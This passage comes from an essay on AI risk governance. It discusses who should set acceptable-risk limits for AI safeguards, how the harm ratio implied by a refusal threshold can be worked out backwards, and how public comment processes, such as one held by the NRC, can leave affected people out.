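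The objection is hard to answer in principle. A developer that sets its own value for C_h decides how much danger other people must live with, and the previous section showed why it may value their losses too little. Supporters of guarantees largely agree. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria, and ARIA funds research on how groups with different attitudes to risk could agree on a specification.

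A developer that releases a model before any public body has set a limit still has to choose a cutoff, and even having no safeguard is a choice about risk. Khlaaf and Myers West would hold AI in defence and critical infrastructure to the limits that already exist for other systems there. That is a workable default for a system that controls a power station, but it is less help with a chatbot that answers biology questions, for which no established limit exists.

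In such cases, developers could at least disclose the trade-off they have made. Montazerhodjat and Lo show that an observer can work backwards from an approval threshold to the relative harms of wrong approvals and wrong rejections that would justify it, and the same method works for a safeguard. If 1 in 100,000 questions on a subject is harmful and a developer refuses them all, that choice is justified only if answering a harmful question does at least 99,999 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. Outsiders could debate that ratio, but to calculate it they would need the developer's estimate of how common harmful questions are.

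Measuring risk and accepting it are also less separate than Starr's account suggests. An engineer who reports a risk with 95% confidence instead of 99.9% has already made a judgement about acceptable error. Public bodies would need to set the confidence level as well as the limit.

A formal public process doesn't guarantee that the people at risk take part. The NRC invited public comments before it let plants reduce their 2% margin. The replies came from four utility companies, the Nuclear Energy Institute and a manufacturer of the new meters, and all were in favour.
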